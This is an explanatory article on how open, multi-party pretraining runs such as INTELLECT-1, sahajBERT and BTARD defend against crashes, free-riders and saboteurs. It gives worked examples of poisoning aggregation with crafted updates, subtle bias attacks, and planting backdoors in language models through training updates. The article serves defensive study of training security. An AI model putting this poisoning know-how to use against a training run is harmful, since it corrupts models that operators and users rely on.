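# How INTELLECT-1, Psyche and other open pretraining runs protected themselves against faulty and dishonest participants

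## What an open pretraining run is and how a participant can damage it

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage in making a language model. A training program feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it slightly better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). Companies normally do this in one data center, on machines controlled by a single owner. An open pretraining run uses computers that belong to several independent parties and communicate over the internet. In the autumn of 2024, for example, the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using computing power from 30 independent contributors on three continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*).

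An open pretraining run has an operator, who starts it and sets its rules, and participants, who contribute the computers. Each participant runs one or more nodes. A node is a machine, or a tightly connected group of GPUs (the processors that do the training), that acts as one member of the run. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 nodes at a time. In a whitelisted run, the operator approves every participant. A permissionless run admits people without individual approval, though it may still set technical requirements. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a permissionless run with no control over who registered or what hardware they brought.

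An open pretraining run relies on strangers' computers, which may fail, and on their owners, who may be dishonest. Engineers use the word "robust" for three largely separate properties, so a run called robust may survive crashes well but have no defense against sabotage. The first property is crash tolerance, which means training continues when machines drop out. The second is detection of idle or copying participants, which means the operator can tell who is claiming credit for work they did not do. The third is resistance to deliberate corruption, which means a participant who tries to spoil the model or plant something in it fails.

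### How many machines train one model

Most of these runs use data-parallel training. Every node holds a complete copy of the model and takes a different batch of text. From that batch it computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight, which measures how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the prediction error. The nodes then average their gradients by an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves them all with the same result, and each node moves its weights a small step in the opposite direction to that average. Since the copies start out identical and receive the same updates, they stay identical, and the group behaves like one machine with a larger batch.

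A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, and the nodes must exchange one at every step. Inside a data center, links between nodes carry up to 3.2 terabits per second. Between INTELLECT-1's nodes, Jaghouar and colleagues had 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second at most. Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed and estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights. One exchange of gradients at 32 bits per entry would take about eight days, so the whole run, with some 235,000 exchanges, would take about 5,000 years. The same calculation for a 10-billion-weight model over a 4-gigabit link gives 160 seconds per exchange. One step of computing in INTELLECT-1 took about 23 seconds, so with an exchange at every step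 the nodes would have spent seven eighths of their time waiting.

The way out is to talk less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed an algorithm, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, that INTELLECT-1 adopted directly and the later Covenant-72B run in a compressed variant. At the start of round *t*, each of *k* workers receives the same shared weights θ. Each then trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, and arrives at weights of its own. It sends the others only the difference between its starting point and its end point. The mean of these differences is the outer gradient:

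$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

A second optimizer, the outer one, treats this mean as if it were an ordinary gradient and computes the new shared weights from it:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \mathrm{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

The difference that each node sends is called its pseudo-gradient. It is the old weights minus the new weights because optimizers subtract gradients. If the outer optimizer subtracts the mean pseudo-gradient once, in full, the new shared weights are the average of the workers' weights. This method is called federated averaging, and researchers first devised it for training on mobile phones. Douillard and colleagues got better models with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' movement into the current one.

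In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight workers averaged once every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for the same amount of compute with an exchange at every step, and it needed 500 times less communication. Those models had at most 400 million weights. Jaghouar and colleagues used the method to train a model with 10 billion, averaging more cautiously every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes. Together with rounding the pseudo-gradients to 8 bits, this cut traffic 400-fold. DiLoCo does make learning less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5.

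Local training still requires every node to hold the whole model. Two of the runs, IOTA and Pluralis-8B, avoid this with pipeline parallelism, which splits the model by layers. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) combines it with data parallelism. A node with the early layers turns text into activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, and passes them to a node with the next layers. This continues until the last node computes the error, and gradients travel back along the chain. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this changes the security problem. Activations go straight from one node to the next without being averaged, so other nodes can't outweigh a bad one. A corrupted signal can also grow from layer to layer until an honest node further down the chain appears to be at fault.

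### What can go wrong

A crash usually does the least damage. Douillard and colleagues simulated lost messages by discarding each worker's update with a probability of 50 percent, and perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent even when the workers held dissimilar data. Losing many nodes at once is more serious. When 4 of 12 disappeared together, INTELLECT-1's operators went back to a saved checkpoint. A slow connection can delay every node. INTELLECT-1's nodes passed their numbers around a ring, so the slowest connection limited the speed of the whole exchange, and fast connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason. A node that has missed a round may also train from stale weights and then report a change calculated from weights that the other nodes have already replaced.

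Good engineering deals with all of this. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the newest version of the method, describes a central synchronizer that waits only for a minimum number of workers, allows late ones a short grace period, and weights each contribution by the number of tokens behind it. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, 16 independent groups kept 86 percent of the cluster's time productive, compared with 40 percent for a single synchronized group. But each worker reports its own token count. Nobody inside one company has a reason to inflate that count, but in a run open to strangers, an inflated count would give a dishonest participant more influence over the model.

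One form of deliberate cheating is free-riding, which means claiming credit or payment for training without doing the work. The crudest way is to send an update of zeros. In a plain mean of 14 updates, this makes each step one fourteenth smaller, which is hard to see in a training curve. Copying another node's update is subtler because the copy is itself a good update, but it counts that node's work twice and adds nothing. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants, which multiplies its pay and undermines any defense that assumes an honest majority.

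A participant can also damage the model itself. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it departs from the protocol in any way, whether through malice or fault, and a broken memory chip can do the same damage as a saboteur. An oversized update can ruin the shared weights in a single round, but the operator will notice the jump in error and can return to a checkpoint. A small bias repeated in every round causes no such jump, and neither does a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only on certain inputs and leaves general performance intact. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, cite an experiment in which attackers with 10 percent of the devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors on the server. Later training does not always remove a backdoor. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised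 Post-Training*, found that one planted during post-training, the stage after pretraining, in a model split by layers still worked in 60 percent of cases after safety training.

### One bad update among fourteen

A single attacker can control a plain average. If 13 honest nodes in a 14-node run send pseudo-gradients of 0.004, 0.005 and so on up to 0.016 for one weight, their sum is 0.130 and their mean is 0.010. The fourteenth node belongs to an attacker who wants the average to be −1, a hundred times the normal size and in the wrong direction. The attacker multiplies −1 by 14, subtracts the honest nodes' sum of 0.130, and submits −14.13, which makes the mean of all 14 values exactly −1.

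The attacker could have picked any other target and done the same to every weight in the model. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that if a rule adds up the updates with fixed nonzero coefficients, one Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector. The attacker hardly needs to know the other updates exactly, since sending −14 without knowing them would have produced −0.991. DiLoCo's outer momentum adds to the harm because each average keeps acting in later rounds. With the settings that Douillard and colleagues recommend (an outer learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9), the effects of an average add up to seven times its own size unless honest updates pull the weights back.

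Two simple changes stop this. One is to take the median (the middle value) instead of the mean. The other is to limit the norm (the length) of each update and scale down any update that exceeds the limit. In this example with one weight, the norm is the size of the number, and a limit of 0.02 leaves every honest value unchanged. The table shows the result of each rule for the huge update and for a modest one of 0.004, the lowest value any honest node sent. Without an attacker, the result would be 0.0100.

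| Rule | Attacker sends −14.13 | Attacker sends 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −1.0000 | 0.0096 |
| Median | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| Mean with a limit of 0.02 | 0.0079 | 0.0096 |

Neither change helps against the modest update, and the median does slightly worse than the plain mean. No test on a single round could identify the attacker's value as dishonest, because an honest node also sent it. If the attacker sends the low value every round, the median falls short by 0.0005 each time. Over 1,000 rounds this adds up to 0.5, as much as 50 rounds of honest training on that weight. The norm limit also applies only to the update as a whole, so an attacker can concentrate the entire permitted change on a few weights. If a million weights each move by 0.01, an honest update has length 10, and an attacker who stays within that length can shift one chosen weight by 10, or by 0.71 after division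 by 14.

The sum over 1,000 rounds is a worst case, because honest gradients pull a weight back once it has drifted to where the error is higher. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved a limit on this correction in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. For any aggregation rule without memory of earlier rounds, there are problems on which the final error stays at least of the order of δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of attackers, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients, which masks the attackers' bias, and μ is the curvature of the error function. Where the function is nearly flat, μ is small, the pull is weak and the damage has no bound. The proof assumes at least four attackers, and more as the rounds go on, so it does not strictly cover one node among 14, but the mechanism is the same.

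To fix this, Karimireddy and colleagues have each worker send a running average of its own gradients, which cancels honest noise over time but leaves a constant bias in place. In the example, averages over 100 rounds would typically put the honest nodes within 0.0004 of 0.010, so a node stuck at 0.004 would clearly stand out. They combine this with a clipping rule, partly because the median can differ from the mean even when every worker is honest. They give a lopsided distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, where more data does not close the gap, and warn that language tasks tend to produce similarly heavy-tailed gradients.

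### Protections inherited from federated learning

Most of the available defenses come from federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model under a central server without sharing their data. The oldest defense is to admit only vetted participants. According to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022), attackers are less likely to gain control of an organization than of a phone or similar device, and requiring some proof of identity at registration makes a Sybil attack harder.

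Norm clipping applies the limit from the example to the length of the whole update. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested it on a model that reads handwritten digits. In every round, one of the 30 clients was an attacker trying to make the model read certain sevens as ones. Most honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 defeated the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not defeat it. The researchers add that an attacker who can plan over several rounds may find a better strategy.

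Robust aggregation replaces the mean of the participants' updates with a result that a minority cannot shift far. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyzes the median of each coordinate and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which selects the one update that is closest to its neighbors. With 14 nodes, Krum can withstand five attackers, but in its basic form it discards the other 13 updates in every round. BTARD, an attack-tolerant protocol designed for volunteer runs, also uses robust aggregation.

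Other defenses test an update's effect on the model instead of inspecting its numbers. A validator, a node that checks other participants, can score an update by measuring the model's error on held-out text before and after applying it. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes an added check against copying, in which each participant gets its own portion of the data and an update earns a negative score if it improves the model more on random text than on that portion. This scoring catches useless and harmful updates but could miss a backdoor that leaves general performance intact.

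A validator can also recompute a sample of a node's work and compare the results. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that some attacks ruin training within a few steps, before a random check is likely to reach them. Duplicate assignment gives the same work to two nodes and compares their answers, which catches more bad work but can use half of the computing power. Blanchard and colleagues noted earlier that if every machine repeats every computation, there is no reason to distribute the work.

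Finally, operators can record each participant's behavior and pay accordingly. Lidin and colleagues combine loss scores with a rating that accumulates over rounds, and pay participants in blockchain tokens. The rating captures some of the past behavior that a one-round median ignores, but it measures only what the scores measure, and payment gives people a new reason to cheat.

These methods do not carry over unchanged, partly because the updates are so large. A pseudo-gradient for 10 billion weights takes up 40 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry, or 10 gigabytes at 8 bits. A ring all-reduce passes along partial sums, so no node has to collect the individual updates. But a median requires those individual values, and so does a norm check that does not rely on each node to clip its own update honestly. Either one machine must receive 14 large files over ordinary links, or the nodes must divide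 the work and trust one another to do their shares correctly.

The number of participants also matters. Avent and colleagues give typical figures for training on phones: a population of at least a million, with 50 to 5,000 devices in a round and each device likely to take part only once. An open pretraining run may have a dozen nodes that return round after round, so an attacker among them can watch the model and adjust the attack. Sun and colleagues found that their backdoors faded when attackers made up less than 1 percent of the clients, but a single attacker among 14 nodes makes up 7 percent. A small run does let the operator contact every participant directly, which is impossible with a million phones.

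The third difference, which favors the defender, is the operator's control over the data. In federated learning the data are private, and Avent and colleagues set aside many defenses because those defenses need access to the data or a server that can shuffle the data. In an open pretraining run, the operator usually chooses the text and decides who trains on what, and can therefore repeat a node's work, give the same batch to two nodes, or test whether an update fits the data the node was assigned. Repeating a single INTELLECT-1 update in full, though, would occupy eight H100s, among the fastest GPUs of the time, for 38 minutes.

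## The volunteer runs of 2021 and 2022 and the attack-tolerant averaging designed for them

Volunteers supplied most of the computers for the early open pretraining runs, and the models were small. In the spring of 2021, researchers from Yandex, Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and datasets) and several universities recruited 40 people to train sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the volunteers brought 91 devices, with 15 to 35 active at most times, and that the organizers added 16 rented GPUs. The model finished training in eight days, 1.8 times as fast as on a server with eight data-center GPUs.

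sahajBERT had only 17 million weights, so a gradient took up less than 70 megabytes and the nodes could exchange one at every step. Each device worked at its own pace until the group had processed 4,096 examples, and then all of them averaged their gradients and took one step together. If a device vanished, the others processed a few more examples. If a device fell behind, it downloaded the current weights from another. Hivemind, an open-source library for training one model on many people's computers, handled the averaging and kept a shared directory, spread across the nodes, through which they found one another.

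For larger runs, Diskin and colleagues also designed a protection that splits the averaging among small groups, so that one failure spoils only one group's result. With so few participants and so few serious network failures, the best group size was always the whole collaboration, so the averaging was never split.

### Who could join, and what the organizers checked

To join sahajBERT, a volunteer posted a Hugging Face username in a chat channel and waited for an organizer to add it to an allowlist. According to the appendices of *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, an authorization server then confirmed the volunteer's Hugging Face login, checked the allowlist and issued a temporary pass. The pass contained the username, the volunteer's public key and an expiry date, all signed with the server's private key. Members attached it to every request, along with the time, a single-use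 random number and their own signature. This prevented outsiders from impersonating members or replaying intercepted messages.

The organizers also used the allowlist to guard against malicious volunteers. They wanted to admit "only the people motivated by the final result", and they describe no check on the gradients those people sent. The averaging weighted each device's gradient by the number of examples it had processed, so a member who overstated that number would have gained influence.

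Honest volunteers could also damage a run. Fourteen volunteers trained sahajBERT-XL, a larger version of sahajBERT with 72.5 million weights, in 22 days. Some used GPUs and others used TPUs, Google's own training chips. The two kinds of chip used different 16-bit number formats, and mixing the formats made training diverge every time until the organizers switched the TPUs to 32 bits.

The second project was a public demonstration at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2021. *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that generates images from text, similar to OpenAI's DALL-E. The run lasted two and a half months and completed about 80 percent of its schedule. Besides the organizers, 37 volunteers contributed for at least ten minutes each.

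Joining this run was easier than joining sahajBERT. According to the project's web page, also titled Training Transformers Together, volunteers had to log in to Hugging Face or open an account, follow an invitation link to the project's organization and create an access token. The link was on a public page, so apparently anyone could join without prior approval. That makes the run closer to permissionless than to whitelisted, although the accounts let the organizers see who had contributed.

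In an earlier draft of the Training Transformers Together page, the organizers acknowledged that a malicious participant or broken hardware could ruin the weights by sending large numbers instead of correct gradients. They suggested, as one defense, that moderators screen applicants, remove anyone who sent bad gradients and restore the last clean checkpoint. This defense would not have stopped a backdoor or a small, steady bias.

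Borzunov and colleagues write that such runs should authenticate participants "and/or" use averaging that resists outliers. Their own run required a login, but they describe no robust averaging. The nodes followed the sahajBERT procedure and rounded most of the numbers they exchanged to 8 bits. Neither paper reports an attack, an expulsion or a return to a checkpoint. There may have been no attacks, since the participants were a few dozen unpaid enthusiasts.

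### How BTARD works

According to the draft page, a better formula for the average would not have been enough, because the volunteers did the averaging themselves, each for a part of the gradient, and a dishonest one could return a false result to everybody else. Three members of the sahajBERT team had already worked on this problem. In June 2021, the month the sahajBERT paper appeared, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) proposed BTARD, a Byzantine-tolerant form of all-reduce that needs no trusted server, in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*.

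At each step, every node computes a gradient and cuts it into as many pieces as there are nodes. It publishes a hash of each piece, a short fingerprint that commits the node to those exact numbers. Then it sends the first piece to node 1, the second to node 2 and so on. Node 1 combines everyone's versions of the first piece and sends the result to every node, and the other nodes do the same with their pieces. The traffic per node stays about the same however many nodes take part.

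To combine the versions, a node uses CenteredClip, the clipping rule that Karimireddy and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier. It starts with a guess *v* and repeatedly corrects it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\left\{1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right\}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the piece from node *i*, and τ is the clipping radius. A piece within distance τ of the guess contributes its full difference from the guess, while the difference for a piece further away is scaled down to length τ. The node repeats the correction until the guess stops changing. With a very large τ the result is the ordinary mean, and with a very small τ it approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the pieces.

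In the earlier example with 13 honest nodes and one attacker, suppose τ is 0.02. Clipping limits the pull of the attacker's −14.13 to 0.02, and the guess settles at 0.0085, compared with an honest mean of 0.0100 and a plain average of −1. If the attacker sends the modest false value of 0.004 instead, it lies within the radius and is not clipped, so the result is 0.0096, the same as the plain average.

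BTARD needs further checks to guard against such modest values and against cheating by the node that does the combining. The checks depend on a random number that nobody can predict. Each node picks a random string, publishes its hash, and reveals the string only after all the hashes are published. The strings together determine the number.

To test the combined pieces, the nodes use this number to pick a random direction. For every piece, each node takes its own clipped difference from the combined result and publishes how far that difference points in the chosen direction. If the result is correct, the clipped differences cancel, so the published values add up to zero. Each node must publish a hash of its result before it knows the direction, so if it falsified the result, the sum will almost certainly not be zero unless accomplices misreport their values. If more than half of the nodes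 find a combined piece suspiciously far from their own, all nodes recalculate the combined piece.

The same random number selects the validators and the nodes they check. Every node draws its batch of text from a public seed, so a validator, instead of computing a gradient of its own, can draw the same batch, recompute the node's gradient and compare hashes. The validator also recomputes the values the node published, which can expose accomplices. Unlike a test of the model's error, this check catches any departure from the assigned work, including a gradient meant to plant a backdoor. An attacker chosen as validator can approve another attacker, but neither can arrange this in advance.

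A validator that finds a mismatch accuses the node, and all the others then repeat the disputed calculation. They ban the cheat and any node that covered for it if the accusation is true, or the accuser if it is false. When an offense has only one witness, such as when a node withholds data from a single other node, the victim can have the offender removed but must leave as well. Each such removal takes out at least one attacker and at most one honest node, so attackers who start as a minority remain one.

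Bans also avoid the error floor that Karimireddy and colleagues had proved for aggregation without memory. A node that keeps cheating will eventually be checked by an honest validator and banned, so Gorbunov and colleagues could prove that the total damage is limited and that training can still reach any desired accuracy.

For runs that admit newcomers, Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation period against Sybil attacks. A new node computes gradients that the others check but leave out of the average, and it gains trust only after passing *T* checks. This makes it ineffective to spread one GPU's work over several identities. If an attacker splits one GPU's time evenly between two identities and *T* is 10, each identity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing probation. A banned attacker can still serve another probation under a new name. The convergence proof does not cover this, and no new nodes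 joined during the experiments.

### What the tests found

Gorbunov and colleagues tested BTARD by training ResNet-18, an image classifier, and pretraining ALBERT-large, the same type of language model as sahajBERT. The attackers behaved honestly at first, then all began attacking at the same time.

| Model | Nodes | Attackers | Validators per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 7 | 1 or 2 | Attackers usually out within 150 steps; with 2 validators and strong clipping, accuracy recovered from every attack |
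| ALBERT-large | 16 | 7 | 1 | Error rose, then recovered much faster than retraining from scratch would have taken |
| ALBERT-large | 64 | 31 | 4 | All attackers out in 100 to 150 steps; error back on its normal curve after about 150 |

In the image test, some attackers reversed their gradients or all sent gradients in one random direction, multiplied by 1,000 in both cases. Others trained on false labels, sent gradients that were 1,000 steps old, or reversed the sign of the honest average and sent a small multiple of it. The attack that required a second validator was "A Little Is Enough", in which the attackers agree on values within the normal spread of honest ones, like the 0.004 in the example. Other defenses, including CenteredClip on a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks. The coordinate-wise median did not train the model properly even without an attacker.

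The attackers were banned roughly as fast as random checks would be expected to catch them. With one validator and 7 attackers among 16 nodes, the probability that an honest validator checks a given attacker is 1/16 × 9/15 per step, or about 1 in 27. Attackers who cheated only every tenth step lasted about ten times longer but did less damage at any one moment.

The language-model tests were less demanding. They left out "A Little Is Enough" and the reversed average, because attackers on separate machines would need an extra round of averaging at every step to coordinate them. The 64-node result comes from one run for each of two attacks. The theory also covers less than the experiments. The main proofs assume at most about a tenth of the nodes are attackers. For the heavy-tailed gradients typical of language training, Gorbunov and colleagues prove convergence only for convex functions, which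 have a single valley, and a language model's error is not convex.

BTARD interfered little with training when nobody attacked. In the image test, final accuracy was 0.6 percent lower with strong clipping and 0.1 percent higher with weak clipping. In the ALBERT test, the error was at most 1.3 percent higher. Validation used one sixteenth of the computing power with one validator among 16 nodes, and one eighth with two. On an ordinary processor, the clipping took up to 0.6 seconds of a 28.6-second step, or about 2 percent, and 0.9 seconds during an attack. Gorbunov and colleagues also attribute 4.6 seconds of the step, or 16 percent, to aggregation and do not explain the difference. The extra communication grows with the number of nodes but not with the size of the model.

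None of these papers reports a public run that used BTARD. In the main language-model test by Gorbunov and colleagues, the 16 machines were rented cloud servers with identical GPUs and the researchers themselves played the attackers, although the paper refers to "actual large-scale training runs". Hivemind's advertised features include coping with slow or unresponsive nodes, but not detecting false gradients. Years later Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, still described Byzantine-tolerant training as something to add eventually.

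### What BTARD assumes

BTARD's validators compare hashes, so an honest recomputation must match the original to the last bit. Different GPU models round differently, and getting them to agree exactly takes special measures, such as those in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The volunteer runs would not have met this condition. In sahajBERT, devices ranged from old gaming cards to data-center GPUs, and each participant shuffled the training text in its own random order, so a validator could not have reproduced a participant's batch. A run with BTARD would have needed public seeds and much more uniform hardware.

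BTARD also assumes that the nodes exchange gradients at every step, starting from weights that everyone knows. INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, in which each node trains on its own between exchanges. To check one update, a validator would have to repeat 100 training steps, with rounding differences building up along the way. It would also need the running averages that the node's optimizer had carried over from earlier rounds. An accusation in BTARD makes every node recompute a single gradient, but in INTELLECT-1 it would halt the whole run for a 38-minute round. If expelling the attackers still took 150 exchanges, as in the tests, it would take about four days instead of an hour or so.

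The limit on attackers is harder to meet in a small run. BTARD requires that attackers control less than half of the nodes, and the one-tenth limit in its proofs would allow only one attacker among INTELLECT-1's 14 nodes. In a permissionless run, a Sybil attack could exceed the limit unless something like the probation period prevents it. BTARD also requires every node to hold the whole model, so it could not be used for IOTA or Pluralis-8B.

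Some kinds of compression create further difficulties. A validator can repeat the 8-bit rounding used in the text-to-image run because it is a fixed calculation. Some later methods send only the largest entries of an update. A node typically keeps the remainder and adds it to its next update, so a validator would need that private remainder as well. The nodes also select different entries, so honest updates can lie further apart relative to their length, and a clipping radius chosen for complete gradients may clip them too.

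## INTELLECT-1: vetted sponsors on a private network

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 from 10 October to 22 November 2024 on 1 trillion tokens of text. The model had almost 600 times as many weights as sahajBERT. Training began on four nodes and gradually expanded to 14. Each node had eight H100s, so at the peak 112 GPUs were training at once, in as many as eight data centers across five countries. Thirty sponsors provided the GPUs. The engineers put most of their effort into making the run survive crashes. They used nothing like BTARD and had little protection against dishonest sponsors beyond control over which machines could join.

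### How a sponsor joined

Jaghouar and colleagues do not explain how Prime Intellect approved its sponsors. The company's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1* (2024), invited anyone to contribute, though for the time being only through its own rental platform. It also named launch partners, including Hugging Face, the research firm SemiAnalysis and Arcee AI, a model developer that later helped with post-training.

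According to Prime Intellect's guide for sponsors, *Rent & Contribute Compute*, a sponsor selected the INTELLECT-1 software image, rented eight H100s to run it on, waited for the installation to finish and then followed the node's contribution on a dashboard. The guide had only a "coming soon" notice for people with their own hardware. It mentioned no application form, identity check or staff approval. During the run, Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that renting GPUs on Prime Intellect's platform was the only way to take part and cost around $20 an hour. If that was the price of a full node, one of the 14 places cost about $480 a day.

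The Covenant-72B report classes INTELLECT-1 as a whitelisted run. The label is fair insofar as the company controlled access. It chose the machines, supplied the software and added new nodes only every few days. But there is little sign that anyone vetted the sponsors. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 26 contributors, about 20 of them by online handles such as @mev_pete and washout_segment_0b. The company may have known some of these sponsors well, and the launch partners may have joined by private agreement.

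A machine rented through the platform ran the company's own code unless the sponsor changed the image. The guide does not state whether sponsors could log in to their machines and change that code. Anyone able to do so could have sent any update.

### The private network and the handling of crashes

All the nodes communicated over a virtual private network from Tailscale, because Gloo, the library that carried out the all-reduce between nodes, works only between machines that can reach each other on a private network. The VPN also encrypted the traffic, so outsiders could not read or alter the updates in transit. It did not protect against a dishonest member, whose false updates would have traveled over the same encrypted connections as everyone else's.

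PRIME, the company's training software, kept a list of active nodes. On each node, a separate process sent a signal called a heartbeat to a central store every 2 seconds. If a node sent no heartbeat for 6 seconds, PRIME removed it from the list. A node that left on purpose sent an exit signal, called a deathrattle, and a crashing node tried to send one too, so that the other nodes did not have to wait 6 seconds to learn it was gone.

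A heartbeat shows only that a machine is running and connected. A node that did no training and sent zeros every round would have stayed on the list as long as its heartbeat process kept running.

If a node failed during an all-reduce, the remaining nodes dropped it and retried the exchange. Since every node held the whole model, the run lost only the failed node's last 38 minutes of training and the time for a second exchange.

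A new node first downloaded the current weights and optimizer state directly from a node already in the run. In the design Prime Intellect announced at launch, the other nodes would keep training in the meantime. The new node would skip the rest of the round and contribute a pseudo-gradient of zero to the next average. A crude free-rider would send the same thing, but the protocol required it of new nodes for one round only.

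Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe any check of the downloaded copy of the model, so a newcomer depended on the honesty of whichever node supplied it. A newcomer that received altered weights would train from the wrong starting point and contribute a misleading update without its operator knowing.

### Why the clip at six standard deviations was no defense

One step in the exchange looks like the norm clipping used in federated learning. To reduce traffic, the nodes sent their pseudo-gradients as 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 different values. PRIME did this separately for each tensor, a block of numbers such as those for one matrix in one layer. The sending node computed the tensor's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and set the range of values it would represent:

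$$[\mu - 6\sigma,\ \mu + 6\sigma]$$

It divided this range into 256 equal buckets and replaced each number with the number of its bucket. Values beyond either end went into the last bucket on that side. The receiver then used a table to replace each bucket number with the average value in that bucket.

The cut-off stops a few extreme values from making the buckets too coarse for all the others. Suppose a tensor has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The range then runs from −0.06 to 0.06, and each bucket is about 0.0005 wide. If the range had to include a single value of 10, each bucket would be about 0.04 wide. Nearly all the ordinary values lie between −0.03 and 0.03, so they would share three buckets and lose most of their information.

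The clip fails as a defense because μ and σ come from the sender's own numbers. An attacker who multiplies the whole update by 1,000 also multiplies σ by 1,000. The range becomes −60 to 60, and the clip cuts off the same entries as in the honest update. The limit of 0.02 in the earlier example worked because it didn't depend on what the attacker sent. A node with altered software could also skip the clip or put false values in the table.

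The ring would have made a real check hard to add, because the nodes mostly passed along partial sums rather than individual updates. A dishonest node could even have replaced a partial sum, and no other node would have had the original to compare it with.

Jaghouar and colleagues describe no check on whether updates were correct, and they report no attacks. Without such a check, the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none happened. A huge false update would have disturbed the loss curve, which the public could follow on a dashboard, but subtler cheating could easily have gone unnoticed. Sponsors had less reason to free-ride than participants in the later paid runs. They were donating expensive computing time, and Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* (2024) lists economic incentives among its future plans.

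### Faults during the run

The problems the engineers did report came from machines and connections. Bandwidth was unreliable from the first few days, so PRIME continuously measured the speed between nodes and looked for the ring order that made the slowest link as fast as possible. This is a variant of the traveling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Even so, some exchanges in the global configuration took up to twice the median time.

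Jaghouar and colleagues tried letting new nodes join without pausing training. Training stayed stable overall, but the newcomers' error jumped slightly in their first steps, so the team chose to stop all the nodes while a newcomer downloaded its copy of the model.

The most serious fault that the INTELLECT-1 Technical Report describes was the loss of 4 of 12 nodes at once, after which the team returned to a checkpoint. PRIME could drop the missing nodes as usual, but losing a third of the nodes affected the stability of training. The report does not explain why the four nodes disappeared or how much work was lost by going back. Checkpoints were also the only remedy the run had against a corrupted model.

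A design that sped up the exchange also introduced a subtler fault. The eight GPUs in a node each held one eighth of the model. In the all-reduce, each GPU exchanged its share with the GPUs holding the same share in other nodes, forming eight groups. This opened several connections at once, which Prime Intellect had found could make transfers up to eight times as fast on some nodes. But each group kept its own list of members. If a failure reached only some of the groups, processes on the same machine could have different lists and wait for different lengths of time. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the result as undefined behavior and call consistent timeouts an open challenge.

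This kind of fault also matters for security because, in a run that doesn't check updates, the operator would have trouble telling whether a bad round came from a faulty machine or from someone imitating the fault.

### What crash tolerance cost in time

Each time a new node joined, the run paused for 30 to 60 minutes. With 12 active nodes, this left 96 GPUs idle and lost 48 to 96 GPU-hours. A new node supplies eight GPU-hours every hour, so it had to train for 6 to 12 hours to make up for the loss. That was acceptable for sponsors who stayed for days. In a run that admitted nodes automatically, a participant with a single node could have kept everyone else idle by repeatedly joining and leaving.

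The distance between the nodes had a larger effect. Utilization is the share of time in which nodes trained and did not communicate:

| Location of the nodes | Median time for an all-reduce | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

At launch, Prime Intellect had advertised 98 percent utilization and exchanges of less than a minute. The run fell short of these figures partly because of the private network. Tailscale was faster than the ordinary internet on some routes, but Jaghouar and colleagues found that overall it had become a bottleneck, especially between continents. They did not measure how much delay it added, so its effect can't be separated from that of distance.

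These percentages cover only rounds in which everything worked. Each is 38 minutes divided by the sum of 38 minutes and the median exchange time, which leaves out pauses for newcomers, repeated exchanges and the return to a checkpoint. Together, these delays probably took considerable time. Jaghouar and colleagues place step 74,700 about 80 percent of the way through training, which implies about 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. If every round had taken 48 minutes, including 10 for the exchange, the run would have lasted 31 days instead of 42.

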